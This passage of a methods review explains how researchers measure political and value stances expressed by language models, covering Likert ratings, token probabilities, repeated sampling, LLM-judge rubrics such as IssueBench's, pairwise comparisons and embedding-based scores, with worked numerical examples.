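The study also counted flips, cases in which the direction of the rating was inconsistent with the rewrite. Flip rates reached 27% for Gemma-3-4B and 19% for the larger Gemma-3-12B. Rewrites that reversed a statement's meaning caused more flips than the others, with the model agreeing with both the statement and its opposite or rejecting both. The larger models flipped less, but they also gave fewer clear answers. The flip rate covers only pairs in which both ratings clearly lean one way, and Gemma-3-12B leaned clearly in just over half of cases.

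Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the network the ratings diverged. A language model processes its prompt through a series of layers, each of which updates an internal vector for every token. They ran the model on the original statement and saved these vectors. They then ran it on the rewritten statement, replaced one vector with its saved counterpart, and checked how far the distribution of ratings moved back towards the original one. Replacing the full output of a middle or late layer moved the ratings back furthest. Replacing only one component of a layer had less effect, and in the larger models it mainly moved the rating towards neutral.

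The results were similar for rewrites that kept the meaning and rewrites that reversed it, so the different kinds of shift may reach the final rating by a shared route. The results don't show where the shift begins, because the researchers replaced vectors only at the last position in the prompt, immediately before the rating, and any effect of the wording must eventually reach that position.

### Can ordinal ratings be averaged?

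If the steps between options are unequal, numbering the options 1 to 5 can hide a rise or fall in the mean rating. Suppose a model answers "agree" to every wording of the wealth-tax claim before a stage of training, and afterwards answers "neutral" half the time and "strongly agree" the other half. The mean is 4 both times. But it would have risen to 4.5 if "strongly agree" should count as 6, and fallen to 3.75 if it should count as 4.5.

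Liddell and Kruschke (2018) argue in *Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models* that averaging can produce false differences, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two groups. Their remedy is an ordered, or cumulative, model. It is the threshold model behind three-way labels with more cuts, *τ*, which the researcher estimates from the data. If the hidden stance behind the answers follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and spread *σ*, the probability of option *k* is

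*P*(*Y* = *k*) = Φ((*τ*ₖ − *μ*)/*σ*) − Φ((*τ*ₖ₋₁ − *μ*)/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the lowest cut is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity. Because the hidden stance has no natural unit, the researcher must fix its zero point and scale, for example by assigning values to two of the cuts.

All three errors appear in a simple calculation with cuts at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5:

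| Version of the model | Mean hidden stance | Spread | Mean rating (1–5) | Error in comparison with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.5 | 4.00 | |
| B | 1.00 | 2.0 | 3.67 | False difference |
| C | 1.56 | 2.0 | 4.00 | Missed difference |
| D | 1.30 | 2.0 | 3.85 | Reversal |

The errors arise because versions B, C and D can give no rating above 5, even when their hidden stance is very strong, while their weaker stances still lower the mean.

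The usual defence of averaging Likert ratings is that means are often good enough. In the cumulative model, if two versions share the same cuts and spread, the one with the higher hidden mean always has the higher mean rating. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) cites a demonstration that some rescaling of the options can reverse virtually any finding based on Likert scales. It then asks how much distortion a reversal would need, and whether people plausibly use scales that unevenly.

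A researcher can also check whether the order of two sets' mean ratings could depend on how the options are numbered. For each option, the researcher compares the two sets' shares of answers at or above it. If one set's share is never lower, no renumbering that keeps the options in order can put its mean below the other's. Versions A and D fail this check because A has more answers at "agree" or above but fewer at "strongly agree".

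The numbers assigned to answer options can affect results from real model data. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) measured how far simulated survey respondents leaned towards socially desirable answers, first by weighting the options by their position on the scale and then by counting only the most desirable one. Under the second method, the measured gap on an immigration policy question changed sign and no longer met the study's criterion for the Netherlands and Germany. That question was the exception, which suggests that a second scoring is a useful check even when the mean is usually adequate.

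The cumulative model has weaknesses when applied to language models. At temperature zero, repeated ratings don't vary, so the researcher needs several questions or wordings to estimate a spread. Comparisons over time usually assume that the cuts stay fixed, so if training only makes a language model more likely to use "strongly", the estimates will show a change of stance.

### Stated strength and written strength

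A model that picks "strongly agree" may not argue strongly for the claim in an essay. The rating is a single choice from a list, whereas an essay leaves room for qualifications and objections. The word "strongly" also has no fixed meaning across models. In *Probable but Not Valid*, people chose an extreme option in 27% of their answers and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 2.4%. A model that almost never uses the ends of a scale will give the same "agree" to claims it would defend mildly and claims it would defend strongly.

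In Huang's study, models' ratings predicted the decisions they stated in free text, with a median correlation of 0.87. But the judge recorded only which course of action the model chose, if any, and not how forcefully it argued. *Think Again!* (2025), which gave models Likert questions on controversial topics, warns that models tend to misrepresent their own biases.

Experiments on a model's internal activity suggest that ratings and written arguments have a common source but can differ in strength. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B to judge 175 value statements, both by choosing "support" or "oppose" and by rating them from 0 to 9. The main direction of variation in the model's internal activity was similar in the two formats, with a correlation of 0.76 at the best-matching layer. A separate component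 appeared to track the strength of the judgment.

Lu and colleagues then pushed the model's activity along the main direction while it wrote an argument about a controversial statement and a one-sentence conclusion. Within the same response, each unit of push moved the stance of the conclusion by 0.785 but that of the argument by only 0.467.

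## What do the probabilities behind an answer show that the answer does not?

A Likert rating shows only the option the model chose. A researcher who can read the probabilities behind it can also see how likely the model was to choose the other options, often from a single request.

### From option keys to a distribution

Each option needs a short key, such as a letter or digit, that the model can produce as one token. The researcher writes the question, lists the options with their keys and ends the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:", so that the next token should be a key. The researcher then reads the model's log probability for each key and takes the exponential, which gives an ordinary probability *q*. If several tokens stand for the same option, such as "yes", "Yes" and "YES", the researcher adds up their probabilities. Dividing by the total for all the options makes the results sum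 to one:

*p*ₖ = *q*ₖ / Σ *q*

Studies usually report one of three summaries of this distribution. The modal answer is the option with the highest *p*. The expected score is Σ *p*ₖ*s*ₖ, where *s*ₖ is the number assigned to option *k*. (Researchers can apply the same weighted average to the scores of an LLM judge.) Entropy, which Scherrer and colleagues used to measure certainty, is lower when the model is more certain.

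Suppose two models rate the claim that governments should tax large fortunes every year:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 2, disagree | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 3, neutral | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 4, agree | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 5, strongly agree | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Modal answer | Agree | Agree |
| Expected score | 3.97 | 2.57 |
| Entropy | 0.41 bits | 1.88 bits |

Model B's raw probabilities for the five digits add up to 0.80, and the rest goes to words such as "I" and "As" that would open a sentence. Dividing each digit's probability by 0.80 makes the five sum to 1, so the raw probability of 0.304 for "4" becomes 0.304/0.80 = 0.38.

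Each model's modal answer supports the tax. But model B assigns 55% of its probability to the two options that oppose the tax, and its expected score is below the midpoint of 3. If a researcher asked model B the question many times, most of its answers would oppose the tax.

### Certainty is not intensity

The summaries can blur the difference between certainty and intensity, as four distributions on the seven-point scale from −1 to +1 show:

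| Distribution | Expected score | Average strength | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% "slightly agree", 5% neutral | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 bits | 0.07 |
| Two thirds "strongly agree", one third "strongly disagree" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.92 bits | 0.94 |
| Half "agree", half "strongly agree" | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 bit | 0.17 |
| Half "strongly agree", half "strongly disagree" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 |

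Average strength here is the mean of the scores, ignoring their signs. A model that puts two thirds of its probability on one extreme and one third on the other has almost the same expected score as a model that puts 95% on "slightly agree", although the first model would never choose that answer. A model split evenly between the extremes has a neutral expected score, although it would never give a neutral answer.

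Entropy doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it ignores the order of the options. It is 1 bit for a model that splits its probability evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree", and also for one that splits it evenly between the two extremes. The standard deviation is larger in the second case, so it is useful to report as well when the options have an order.

### Votes on parliamentary motions

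Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, measured certainty on real political decisions. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. To avoid persuasive language, they kept only the clauses that propose an action. They then told the models to vote and to reply only "for" or "against". With *P*₊ and *P*₋ as the probabilities of those two words, certainty is

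max(*P*₊, *P*₋) / (*P*₊ + *P*₋)

which runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini had certainty close to 1 on nearly all motions. Llama 3 8B was moderately certain, and Llama 2 7B much less so. In this sample, the more certain models also tended to be more consistent. The two GPT models rarely changed their votes when the researchers reworded the prompt, while several of the small open models changed theirs more often.

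Chen and colleagues introduce the measure in response to the complaint that fixed choices hide the strength of a preference. The formula measures certainty, not intensity, so it doesn't support their reading of the GPT models' high values as a sign of strong ideological commitments.

The formula also leaves out any third option. In the Spanish test the models could abstain, so a model with 10% on "for", 2% on "against" and 88% on "abstain" would get a certainty of 0.83. The effect was probably small, since Chen and colleagues report that the models always answered "for" or "against".

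### When the first token is not the answer

The method assumes that the model's most probable key matches the answer it would give in writing. Two 2024 studies found that this was often false. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 questions on public issues from OpinionQA, each with the options in ten orders. They used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply, then compared it with the most probable letter. The mismatch rate for Llama 2 was 66.2% in the 7B version and 13.3% in the 70B version.

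Refusals were an important cause of the mismatch between the most probable letter and the written answer. Llama 2 7B refused in writing to answer about half the questions, even when one of the option letters had the highest probability among the keys. In other cases the reply opened with a word such as "Sure", so the first token wasn't the model's answer. Showing the model a sample answer made the mismatch worse. With "Answer: C" in the example, the most probable letter for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

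In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first tokens did when the options were reordered. For Llama 2 7B under the loosest instruction, the entropy over the ten orders was 0.41 for written answers and 1.19 for first tokens. Some of that consistency may come from refusals, because a model that refuses in every order has given the same answer ten times.

On a test with correct answers, researchers can check whether the first token or the written answer is more accurate. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and found that the two disagreed at rates from 10.2% for Mistral 7B to 56.8% for Gemma 7B. Gemma scored 50.8% on its written answers and 30.2% on its first tokens. It usually began by repeating "Answer:", which pushed the letter to the third token. Reading that token instead helped slightly, but the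 written answers remained more robust.

These rates describe small models from 2023 and early 2024 and should not be applied to current systems. A mismatch is less likely when a model follows the required format. In the parliamentary study, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B gave no invalid replies, while Mistral 7B gave invalid replies on 14.9% of the Dutch motions. When a reply consists of one permitted word and the temperature is zero, the most probable word is the answer. The model might still take a different side in a free essay.

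In a larger test on somewhat newer models, first-token probabilities were still less consistent than free-text answers. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, using 32 million simulated responses. They varied the order of the options and whether the options had keys, then measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. In the largest models, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.76 for free text that the same model then classified. Allowing only tokens from the listed options raised the first-token figure to 0.53. The models were imitating American and German voters, so the results are only indirect evidence about the opinions a model expresses without a role.

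### Probability outside the options

Dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options hides how large that total was. If the keys together have 2% of the probability, a split of 1.5% to 0.5% becomes 75% to 25%, which looks confident. Researchers should therefore report the total alongside the rescaled figures.

The problem is worst in models that have only been pre-trained. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found that when they asked such a model a political question, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens. Researchers therefore have no sound baseline for measuring what post-training changed.

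They therefore proposed Questionnaire Modeling, in which the prompt contains a partly completed questionnaire. Each prompt lists 60 policy questions with the answers of one of 192 candidates who had won seats in the Swiss parliament, and ends with a new question. The researchers average the rescaled probability of "yes" over the politicians and subtract the share who actually said yes. A positive score means that the model overestimates agreement.

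The completed questions make "yes" or "no" the natural continuation, and they also reduce the effect of wording. Across 50 paraphrases of each target question, the standard deviation of the bias score for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 30.1 percentage points without the questionnaire to 11.5 with it. Replacing the real answers with random ones still lowered it to 19.9, and in the 8B model random answers worked almost as well as real ones. Much of the reduction therefore comes from showing the model the format.

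A bias score can change sign without the model having moved from agreement to disagreement. On the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time, the bias of Llama 3.1 70B was +21.0 points before instruction tuning and −26.5 after it. About 30% of the politicians agreed with the statement, so the model's average probability of "yes" fell from roughly 51% to 3%. The earlier version was close to an even split, despite its positive score. The scores also describe how a model predicts other people's answers, not the stance it expresses when a user asks it directly.

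Further training can also break the link between an option and its letter. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on web pages that individual people had visited. On a set of control questions with four options, the trained models performed at chance level when the researchers scored the option letters, but got 70% to 72% right when the researchers scored the wording of each option.

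To score the wording, the researcher averages the log probability of each option's tokens, so that long options aren't at a disadvantage. Some phrases are likely after any prompt, so a further correction subtracts the score the same option gets after a neutral prompt. In one case, training seemed to improve the match between the models' answers and those of the people concerned by 5 percentage points, but the improvement disappeared with the correction. These were knowledge questions, but common phrases such as "somewhat agree" could cause the same problem in an opinion survey.

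### Temperature and truncation

Haller and colleagues warn that scores taken from token probabilities usually change with the temperature and with any cut-off that discards unlikely tokens. They set the temperature to 1 and read the ten most likely tokens. A different temperature *T* replaces each probability *p* with a value proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), which keeps the options in the same order but changes their average. At temperature 0.2, model B's expected score rises from 2.57 to 3.18, crossing the midpoint, so the model seems to change sides although only the temperature has changed.

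Cut-offs have a smaller effect in this example. Suppose a service returns only the five most likely tokens, and for model B these are "4", "1", "2", "I" and "As". The probabilities of "neutral" and "strongly agree" are then treated as zero, and the expected score falls from 2.57 to 2.49. The loss can be greater with rarer options or a longer scale.

If a service returns the probability only for text it has produced, the researcher can supply each possible answer in turn and ask for its probability. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) used this method with Llama 3.1, making five requests per question, one for each answer option.

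### Sharper distributions and hidden reasoning

Post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compared two versions of Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics problems. The pre-trained version spread its probability over several first tokens, while the instruction-tuned version put nearly all of it on one. The tuned version solved almost as many problems when it had to begin with a less likely token, so the probability of a first token was a poor guide to which opening led to a better answer.

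Token probabilities are similarly concentrated on opinion questions. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked six instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer surveys as members of particular groups. On a scale from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (evenly spread), the average entropy of the token probabilities was 0.32, compared with 0.75 for the human answers.

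In the Swiss questionnaire test, the standard deviation of the probability of "yes" across all politicians and questions was 9 points for Llama 3.1 70B before instruction tuning and 41 points after it. The tuned model also predicted the politicians' answers much better, so some of its greater certainty was justified. But sharpening the probabilities alone has the same effect as lowering the temperature. It can change an expected score even if the options stay in the same order of probability, as happened with model B. A researcher could mistake that change for a shift in values.

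Models that write out their reasoning before they answer pose a different problem. By the time such a model reaches the option key, it has usually settled on a side, and the probability of the key depends on the reasoning already written. The overall probability of an answer is the average over all the lines of reasoning *r* the model might have produced:

*P*(answer) = Σ *P*(*r*) × *P*(answer | *r*)

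If 60% of a model's lines of reasoning end in support for a wealth tax and 40% in opposition, and the model then puts 99% on the answer that matches its reasoning, a single reading gives 0.99 for one side. The true probability of support is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, which a researcher can find only by letting the model reason many times.

### What commercial services return

Anyone who runs an open model can read the whole probability distribution, but companies that sell access to closed models decide how much of it to reveal. Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but later withdrew them for newer models. When J_Kvt asked about Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash on Google's developer forum (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally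 no longer return them.

OpenAI has provided token probabilities inconsistently. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, users tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. They could generally get the probability of the token the model had chosen, but requests for the probabilities of alternative tokens, which researchers need, often failed. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list whenever the request also specified the reply's format.

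According to an error message quoted in the first thread, the service doesn't support token probabilities when reasoning is switched on. The documentation page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" and none that turns reasoning off. If the same rule applies, researchers can't get token probabilities from that model. Liu and colleagues did get them from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

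### Asking the same question many times

The usual substitute for reading token probabilities is to send the same prompt repeatedly and count the answers. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities approximate the frequencies over many identical queries, so the two methods should agree for single-token answers. Repeated sampling also works for written answers, records refusals, and averages over different lines of reasoning.

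Its drawback is the number of requests. If the true share of an answer is *p* and the samples are independent, the 95% margin of error after *n* samples is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *n* gives these approximate numbers:

| Margin of error | Samples if the share is 50% | Samples if the share is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 96 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 138 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 384 |
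| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,457 |

A researcher needs about twice as many samples from each of two versions of a model to estimate the difference between them with the same margin as for one version alone. For an expected score, the margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √*n*. With 100 samples, the margin on the five-point scale is ±0.06 for model A and ±0.26 for model B.

Many studies use far fewer samples. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) repeated each request 20 times for 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group, or 33,600 requests. With 20 samples, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about ±22 points. That is too wide for a conclusion about one combination, but an average over hundreds of combinations can be precise. A rare answer with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of never appearing in 20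 samples, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300. The margin of error also leaves out variation between wordings of the prompt, which more samples of the same prompt can't reduce.

Sampled answers also depend on the temperature the researcher sets. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name a destination for a flight from Indianapolis, with the temperature at 0.2, and every reply was Chicago's O'Hare airport. This doesn't show that the model has only one answer, because at that temperature an 80–20 split between two options becomes about 99.9 to 0.1, and 300 samples would all be identical about three times in four. A researcher who wants the model's own probabilities has to sample at temperature 1.

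Two shortcuts need only one request. A researcher can ask the model to write many answers in a row, such as a string of 30 digits, which *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes as making the model act as its own sampler. Or the researcher can ask the model to state a percentage for each option. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the stated percentages were closer to the human survey results than the token probabilities were. But for three open models playing national respondents, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. Stated percentages may estimate a group's opinions well, but they are a poor guide to which option the model itself would choose.

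## How is free text turned into a score, and how far can the score be trusted?

Many commercial models no longer provide token probabilities, and users mostly read paragraphs, not multiple-choice answers. Researchers can instead let a model write freely and then score the text. They often give an LLM judge a rubric that describes what each grade means. A judge can also compare texts two at a time, and a statistical model then uses the comparisons to place all the texts on one scale. Software can also measure how closely a text resembles sentences with a known stance. Some evaluations score hedging, refusal and one-sidedness separately instead of combining them into one score.

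### A five-point rubric for essays

The largest set of prompts for this purpose is *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2025. It combines 212 political issues with 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", all extracted from 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative framing ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), which makes 2.49 million prompts in all. The paper's own tests used 1,000 of the templates.

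Llama 3.1 70B was the judge. Its instructions define five grades and a code for refusals, shown here with a wealth tax as the issue:

| Code | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, only pro | Exclusively (100%) highlights the case for | An essay that lists benefits and no drawbacks |
| 2, mostly pro | Overwhelmingly (about 90%) highlights the case for, with a small mention of opposing views or a qualification | The same essay with a closing line about rich people leaving |
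| 3, neutral or ambivalent | Describes the issue neutrally or gives a roughly balanced view | An essay with equal space for both sides |
| 4, mostly con | Overwhelmingly highlights the case against | An attack on the tax that concedes one benefit |
| 5, only con | Exclusively highlights the case against | An attack on the tax with no concession |
| Refusal | Declines to engage, or calls the request inappropriate or harmful | "I'm sorry, but I can't write about this." |

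These grades measure how one-sided a text is, not how intense it is. A calm list of the tax's advantages gets a 1, while a furious demand for the tax gets a 2 if it concedes a single objection. The rubric also has no grade that fits an essay with about 70% of its arguments on one side, which leans too clearly for a 3 but isn't lopsided enough for a 2 or a 4.

Röttger and colleagues chose the judge by trying 13 models and eight versions of the instructions on 500 texts that two of them had graded by hand. The two disagreed on only 14 texts, probably because the team had written detailed guidelines together. After the models under study had all answered, the lead author graded another 900 texts, and the judge gave the same grade to 695 (77%).

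Most of the judge's mistakes were about degree. Of the 712 texts the author placed on one side or the other, the judge put only five on the opposite side. It confused "only" with "mostly" far more often, and did so unevenly. The author gave 203 texts a 1 and 172 a 5, while the judge gave 166 a 1 and 181 a 5. A researcher who relied on this judge would therefore find a model's supportive texts a little more hedged, relative to its critical ones, than they are.

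The published instructions also mistakenly call a typical grade 4 text a core example of grade 2. This seems to have done little harm. Across both hand-graded sets, the judge gave a 2 to only three of the 226 texts hand-graded as 4.

### What IssueBench found

A model had a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue got the same code when the prompt didn't ask for a side. All ten models had one on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues and was supportive on 67, neutral on 69 and opposed on 44. The issues it opposed include racism and domestic violence, where few people would want a balanced essay, but it also wrote very positively about contested matters such as gender-inclusive language.

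The models expressed very similar opinions on all but a few topics. One exception was internet restrictions in China, where the Qwen and DeepSeek models often wrote neutrally and the others negatively.

Hedging is visible with five grades but would be lost with three labels. On 167 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote a positive text when the prompt asked for one. On 77 of those 167, most of its texts were only "mostly pro", meaning they mentioned drawbacks the user hadn't asked for.

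To compare the models with American voters, Röttger and colleagues went back to three categories. For each of 20 issues, they took the share of texts in favour minus the share against, and did the same with the votes of visitors to the website iSideWith. On this scale from −1 to +1, the models were on average 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican ones. The judge's confusion of "only" with "mostly" can't affect this result, because both grades count as the same side. However, the visitors chose to take part, and 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

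Other researchers keep the separate grades and average them. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) places answers on a similar five-point scale between two poles, leaves out refusals, and subtracts 3 from the mean grade to get a lean between −2 and +2. As with Likert ratings, averaging assumes that the steps between grades are equal. With IssueBench's wording they are plainly unequal, because the share of supportive content falls from 100% at grade 1 to about 90% at grade 2 and roughly half at grade 3.

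### Favourite numbers

Judges don't use long scales evenly, so lengthening the scale doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, using three sets of texts that people had already compared in pairs. The sets were 334 survey answers expressing more or less fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements attacking opponents more or less harshly, and 3,499 statements from US congressional hearings with varying amounts of grandstanding. Fear, harshness and grandstanding each run from a little to a lot, whereas a stance scale has opposite ends and a midpoint.

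When five Llama and Qwen models rated the texts from 1 to 9, their scores bunched on a few values, a pattern called heaping. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often give multiples of 5 or 10, possibly because round numbers are more common in their training text. In one large training corpus, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent".

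Heaping makes change harder to detect. If a judge gives almost every supportive text an 8, its scores miss changes in enthusiasm, much as a three-way label does.

The main remedy for bunched scores is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities the judge assigns to their tokens, instead of taking the most probable rating. Licht and colleagues found that this improved ratings of advertisements and speeches in nearly every setting, and of survey answers in most. It helps less when the judge puts almost all the probability on one rating. Llama 3.3 70B's weighted scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, still bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1.

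Researchers often check a judge by rank correlation, which can miss this problem because it only measures whether the judge puts texts in the same order as people do. When the models rated the advertisements without examples, Llama 3.3 70B had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the human scores and Qwen 2.5 72B had 0.91. But the typical size of the error (the root mean squared error) was 0.29 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Either judge could find a model's most one-sided essays. The size of the error is more important for measuring how far an average has moved, because that also requires the distances between scores to be right.

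All five judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. On IssueBench's 500 hand-graded texts, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash later outperformed every judge in the original test. Better models don't solve the separate problem of access to probabilities. Licht and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, whose service returned only the 20 most likely tokens. For more than 90% of the texts, those tokens didn't include all nine possible ratings.

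### How long should the scale be?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The raters could give fractional scores on all three, so even the 0–5 scale allowed fine distinctions. The items came from six existing tests, including a toxic language test and Scherrer and colleagues' moral scenarios.

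Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. Li and colleagues measured this agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls if one group consistently scores higher than the other, even when both rank the items the same way. The best scale varied by test, though, so 0–5 isn't a safe choice for all purposes.

Each model's scores on different scales also differed after conversion to a common range. They matched well for toxicity and the moral scenarios, but much less well for open-ended judgments of quality, such as how well a text summarizes an article. Agreement on an essay's stance probably falls somewhere in between. A researcher who grades an old model from 0 to 10 and a new one from 0 to 5 therefore can't assume that halving the first set of scores makes the two comparable. A 0–5 scale is also awkward for stance because its midpoint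 is 2.5, and a judge that tends to give whole numbers has none for a balanced text.

### Comparing texts two at a time

People often find it easier to decide which of two texts goes further than to give either a number. The same question can go to an LLM judge: "Which of these essays supports a wealth tax more strongly?" The Bradley–Terry model then turns many such choices into scores. It gives every text *i* a position *z*ᵢ and assumes that the probability of *i* winning against *j* is

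*P*(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*ᵢ) + exp(*z*ⱼ))

The software finds the positions that make the observed choices most probable. A lead of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of the time. If essay A beats B at that rate, and B beats C at the same rate, then A leads C by 2 and should beat C 88% of the time, even if the judge never compared them.

When the judge compares texts in pairs, it doesn't give them numbers, so it can't favour a particular score such as 8. The drawback is the number of comparisons. A thousand essays form 499,500 pairs, although a sample is usually enough. People had compared each of the 935 advertisements with about 20 others, which covered 9,489 of the 436,645 possible pairs. The judge should also see each pair in both orders, because it may favour the text in a certain position.

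Licht and colleagues expected comparisons to help, since they help human raters, but direct ratings did as well or better at ordering the texts once they had been weighted by probability. The size of the error gives a less clear answer. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 72B with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Texts | Rank correlation, pairs | Rank correlation, weighted ratings | Error, pairs | Error, weighted ratings |
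|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The ratings match the human order better in all three rows, while the comparisons have the smaller error in two. The comparisons' smaller error may be partly because the human scores are also Bradley–Terry scores. Comparisons are still a reasonable way to avoid heaping for a researcher without access to token probabilities.

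Bradley–Terry scores have no zero point, because the formula depends only on differences, so adding 10 to every *z* changes nothing. This is a drawback for measuring stance. The scores can show that one essay is more favorable to the tax than another, but not whether either one supports it. A researcher can fix the zero by including a few essays that people have judged to be balanced. To measure a value shift, the researcher must also put texts from before and after training in the same pool and compare them with each other, since separate pools would produce separate scales.

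### Similarity to anchor sentences

Researchers can also score text with an embedding model instead of a judge. The model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. The researcher writes an anchor sentence for each point on a scale and compares the text with each anchor.

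Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, use this method and call it semantic-similarity rating. They subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all five and rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose an answer about a wealth tax has similarities of 0.30, 0.35, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.48 with anchors from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Subtraction gives 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.18, and rescaling gives about 0, 0.08, 0.20, 0.42 and 0.30. The expected score is 3.93. To make the score depend less on the anchors' exact wording, Maier and colleagues average the results over six sets of anchors.

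They built the method to simulate consumers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the participants in 57 surveys about personal care products, which had drawn 9,300 human responses. When asked for a number, the models nearly always chose 3, although most people had chosen 4 or 5. When they answered in words, the results were much more realistic:

| Method, with GPT-4o | Similarity to the human distribution (0 to 1) | Correlation across products, as a share of the achievable maximum |
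|---|---|---|
| The model gives a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| The model writes an answer, then rates it in a second request | 0.72 | 85% |
| The model writes an answer, and anchors convert it | 0.88 | 90% |

The maximum in the last column is the correlation that repeating the surveys with new people would give. Anchors and a second request did about equally well on this measure with Gemini.

A realistic spread of answers doesn't prove that the scores are right. When Gemini received no details about the consumer it was playing, its answers matched the human distribution even better, at 0.91, but the correlation fell from 92% of the maximum to 50%. The answers were generally positive, as people's were, but depended much less on the product.

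These results only partly apply to political opinion. Maier and colleagues adjusted their anchors by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they could check the scores against real customers. Researchers who want to measure the stance a model expresses in its own answers can't use a human distribution as the correct result, so people have to read a sample of the texts instead. The spread of the converted scores is also easy to misread because it depends on how close the text is to several anchors. A model that gives the same vague answer every time would get a wide spread despite being completely certain.

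With only two anchors, the method produces a stance score directly. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated discussions among language models and scored each message *t* as

*z* = sim(*t*, *pro*) − sim(*t*, *anti*)

where *pro* and *anti* are texts for and against the proposition. An ordinary embedding model may find two texts similar because they share a topic, even if they take opposite sides, so they used one designed to be sensitive to stance. Still, a score near zero only means that the message is about equally similar to both anchors. This could be a balanced argument, a refusal or a remark about the weather, so the score repeats the problem of the neutral label.

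Their main finding was that the language models' opinions drift towards a position that depends on the model and the topic. Adding this pull to a mathematical model of the discussions reduced its prediction error by up to 88%. We can be more confident that the pull exists than that its estimated position is right. In the linear versions of the mathematical model, if the anchors made every score 0.2 too high, the estimated position would also be 0.2 too high, and the predictions would fit just as well. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the zero point is correct.

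### Separate scores for hedging, refusal and one-sidedness

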